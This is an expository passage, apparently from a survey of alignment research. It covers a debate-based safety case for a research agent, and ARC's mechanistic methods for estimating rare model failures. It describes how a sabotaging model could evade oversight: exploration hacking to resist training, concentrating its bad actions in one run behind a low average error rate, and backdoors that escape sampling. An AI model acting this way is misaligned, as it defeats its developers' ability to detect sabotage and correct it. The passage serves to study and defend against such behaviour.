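Cryptography has a proved example of a result that holds for an ideal component and fails for every real one. Cryptographers often prove a scheme secure on the assumption that everyone can consult a perfectly random public function, then replace that function with a hash function, a short program whose outputs look random. *The Random Oracle Methodology, Revisited* (Canetti, Goldreich and Halevi, 1998) constructs schemes that are secure with the random function but insecure with any replacement. In simplified form, one scheme signs messages normally unless the message is a program that correctly computes the function's output on the program's own text, in which case it reveals the secret key. Nobody has more than a negligible chance of writing such a program for a random function, but anyone can submit a real function's own code. These schemes were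 contrived to fail, and the attack depends on real functions having short descriptions, which random ones lack. A model that falls short of a Hugh-level contract will do so for other reasons. The theorem shows that moving from the ideal component to a real one needs a separate argument, but it gives no reason to expect any particular alignment result to fail.

### Turning assumptions into a safety case

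One way to supply that argument is to list the idealisations as claims and look for evidence for each. A safety case sets out the reasons and evidence for believing that a system is safe in a particular setting. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Marie Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute outline one for a slightly superhuman agent that does research inside an AI company. The agent works in an offline datacentre for about 12 hours on a task that would take people one or two weeks, then sends back a report. The developers then reset the datacentre. The main danger Buhl and colleagues consider is that the agent sabotages the research, for instance by faking results.

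The developers train the agent by debate and continue the training while it is in use. The case then rests on four claims:

1. Training has brought the debaters close to their best possible play.
2. When they play that well, the agent's answers are wrong in at most a small fraction of cases.
3. This fraction stays small while the agent is in use.
4. The agent can't cause an unacceptable outcome with so few errors.

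#### Has training found the best play?

The developers can check fairly easily that training has stopped improving the debaters, but they also need to know that good debaters exist within realistic limits on computation. The sketch requires a proof of this, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues have since supplied part of one. Their theorem on prover-estimator debate shows that an honest estimator can win on average with effort comparable to a dishonest prover's, though training would still have to find that estimator.

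The hardest part is showing that training ended at the best play. The only evidence Buhl and colleagues offer, which they call weak, is that computers can quickly solve much simpler games whose strategies fit in a table. They worry most about exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying certain strategies so that training never reinforces them. For example, a debater might know a strong counterargument but never use it. Jang, Falck and colleagues found in *Exploration Hacking* (2026) that language models can learn to resist reinforcement learning in this general way.

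The sketch therefore requires an "exploration guarantee", meaning evidence that the model isn't passing up much reward. This is close to Christiano's stronger condition on reinforcement learners, and conveniently, it doesn't require anyone to define or detect scheming. But Buhl and colleagues don't know how to obtain a robust guarantee. One idea is to freeze Alice, the prover, and continue training Bob, the estimator, against her. If her reward hardly falls, that is some evidence that she wasn't holding back. The test would be less convincing if Bob might be holding back too.

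#### Does the best play produce true answers?

Nobody can check the agent's hardest answers directly, so Buhl and colleagues compare the debate with an imaginary process, M. M would explore every argument and counterargument and ask a human judge about every endpoint. The developers have to show that debate gives nearly the same answers as M, and that M's answers are mostly true.

The comparison with M has the best theoretical support of any part of the case, because the theorem covers it for stable arguments. The sketch gives no evidence on whether arguments about real research questions are stable. Instability should make the system less useful but not unsafe, since the protocol is meant to return no answer when an argument is unstable.

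The claim that M would be right has less support. An experienced researcher may know that an approach won't work without being able to set out the reasons as a chain of arguments. A debater might also use a word in two senses. If "faster" means fewer steps in one branch of the argument and less time in another, each endpoint may be true while the conclusion is false. A judge who sees only endpoints would not notice the change in meaning, and prover-estimator debate has no rule against it.

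Random mistakes by judges should average out over training, but shared biases won't. Developers could look for biases by running trial debates on questions with known answers, though judges may do worse on questions without known answers. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, people who had read a debate did only a little better than chance. They judged whole debates on unfamiliar subjects, whereas M concerns small final questions, so the evidence is only indirect. The plan also uses a model to simulate the human judges during training, and the developers would have to show that it does so faithfully. Buhl and colleagues expect good human input to be one of the hardest parts of the case.

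#### Will it stay that way, and is that enough?

To keep the error rate low in use, the developers would debate every action the agent takes and retrain it after every k decisions. Let ρ be the most that one decision can cost and T the total number of decisions. Ignoring constant factors, the total loss compared with an aligned system is then at most about

ρk√T + ρε′T,

where ε′ is the error rate that remains even at the best play. With ρ = 1, k = 10 and ε′ = 1%, the first term is 1,000 and the second 100 after 10,000 decisions. After 100 million decisions, they are 100,000 and 1,000,000. More frequent retraining reduces only the first term, so in a long deployment the quality of the debate matters more.

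The argument also works only if ρ is small. If a single decision could do irreparable damage, retraining afterwards would not help. Buhl and colleagues choose a setting in which they think sabotage would take many bad actions, and they pessimistically assume that every error is as harmful as possible. They would then calculate how likely the agent is to make enough errors for sabotage in one run.

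An average error rate isn't enough for this calculation. Suppose a run contains 10,000 actions, one in 1,000 is bad on average, and sabotage takes 40 bad actions. The average run contains ten bad actions, and if errors were independent, a run would almost never contain 40. But an agent trying to sabotage the work could behave perfectly in three runs out of four and take 40 bad actions in the fourth, with the same average. Retraining during each run should make such bursts harder, provided it happens often enough and debate detects the bad actions. The developers would also need evidence that the agent can't coordinate between runs or learn during further training to do the same damage with fewer bad actions.

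Buhl and colleagues conclude that their argument is "not strong with current techniques". *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) makes the more general criticism that alignment safety cases differ greatly from those in established safety-critical industries. In those industries, a safety case guides how hazards are managed throughout a system's life, while work on AI has tended to produce a justification once the system exists. The debate sketch partly avoids this criticism because it specifies the training and deployment as well as the final argument. However, it analyses only one threat in detail, and leaves malicious code and the agent's escape from the datacentre to similar arguments that still need to be written.

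### Estimating behaviour from the weights

The debate case relies on judging a model's outputs. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is instead working on a way to estimate a model's behaviour from its internal structure, mainly because sampling is a poor way to learn about rare events. To be 95% confident that a model fails on fewer than one input in a million, a tester would need about three million random trials without a failure. Even then, the result would hold only for inputs like those tested.

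ARC calls its methods "mechanistic". It has no exact definition of the word, but the main rule is never to assume that unexamined behaviour resembles examined behaviour. A member of ARC illustrates this with the numbers up to 2³⁰, about a billion. Each number scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, and the task is to estimate the average score. If somebody checks 1,000 numbers and finds that 530 score +1 and 470 score −1, sampling gives an estimate of 60/1,000, or 0.06. A mechanistic estimator starts from the assumption that the two scores are equally common and unrelated from one number to the next. Under that assumption, the 1,000 results provide no information about the other numbers, so the estimate is 60/2³⁰, or practically zero.

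If the starting assumption is wrong, the estimate may be terrible. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) holds that some structure will then explain the error, and that somebody could describe this structure to the estimator as "advice". ARC's central conjecture, the matching sampling principle, is that for any architecture some mechanistic method does at least as well as sampling, on average over random instances. *Competing with sampling*, a 2025 progress report from ARC, introduced the conjecture. In *Low probability estimation*, a talk about the earlier work, Jacob Hilton describes experiments in which methods that used a model's internals beat naive sampling.

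#### Following a distribution through a network

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest result so far. A multilayer perceptron, or MLP, is a simple neural network in which each layer takes weighted sums of the previous layer's numbers and applies a fixed function to each sum. The task is to estimate the average output of one particular MLP with random weights when its inputs follow a normal distribution.

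Suppose a neuron's total is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and the neuron outputs the total if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Its average output is 1/√(2π), or about 0.399, which can be calculated without trying any inputs. An estimate from 10,000 random inputs would typically be wrong by about 0.006.

Later layers are harder because their totals are only approximately normal and depend on one another. Wu and colleagues describe the numbers in each layer by their cumulants. The first cumulants are the averages, the second are the variances and covariances, and higher ones measure departures from a normal distribution. The algorithm calculates how each layer changes the cumulants up to a chosen order, then uses the new values for the next layer. Tracking higher orders makes the estimate more accurate but takes more computation.

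For a network with n neurons per layer, sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε² to reach a typical error of ε. Wu and colleagues prove that their best method takes time proportional to n/ε². The proof assumes a fixed number of layers, polynomial activation functions, and errors that are small enough compared with 1/n. In experiments with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the method beat sampling across a ten-million-fold range in the amount of computation, and in some cases it matched sampling's accuracy with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic.

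The method's advantage was larger for rare events. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that, using as much compute as N samples would take, the method sometimes estimated probabilities 100 times smaller than 1/N to within 30%. A tester who drew N samples would have about a 99% chance of missing such an event. The estimates can also guide training. The researchers used them to train one network to imitate another without running either on sample inputs, though this did no better than ordinary training. ARC hopes eventually to train models to reduce their estimated probability of catastrophe, so that they could learn to avoid a disaster that never occurred in training.

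#### What remains between this and a real model

The comparison with sampling is based on the number of arithmetic operations. The method often takes longer to run than sampling because the researchers haven't optimised it for hardware. It also performs worse as networks get deeper. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the error depends on the number of layers divided by the number of neurons per layer, and matching sampling when both numbers grow together is an open problem. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* applies related methods outside neural networks, to several standard problems about random mathematical objects.

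A more serious limit is that the method requires random weights. It starts with a normal distribution and adds only the simplest corrections. This works because complicated corrections are unimportant in a random network, but training can make them important. For example, a backdoor that responds only to an exact combination of 20 features depends on a relationship among all 20, so an algorithm that tracked only pairs or triples could easily miss it. *Competing with sampling* reports some progress on trained two-layer networks, but nobody has a general method for trained models.

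ARC plans to watch the network during training, record each new piece of structure as it appears, and pass it to the estimator as advice. One reason is that the backdoor theorems suggest it may be infeasible to extract the same information from the finished weights. According to the ARC member, the group doesn't yet fully understand even one non-trivial example of finding structure and using it as advice.

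Real inputs pose another problem because the requests people send to a chatbot, unlike a normal distribution, have no exact definition. The ARC member suggests learning about the inputs from samples and reserving mechanistic analysis for the model, arguing that training may have optimised the model to look safe, whereas nothing has optimised nature to fool anyone. This is reasonable for weather records, but less convincing for inputs chosen by a hostile user or changed by the model's own earlier outputs, as in Krueger's news service.

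The estimator also needs a mathematical function that scores each output or outcome, so that it has something to estimate. The ARC member considers this the most neglected part of the programme and expects it to be years before anyone can test a candidate function with ARC's methods.
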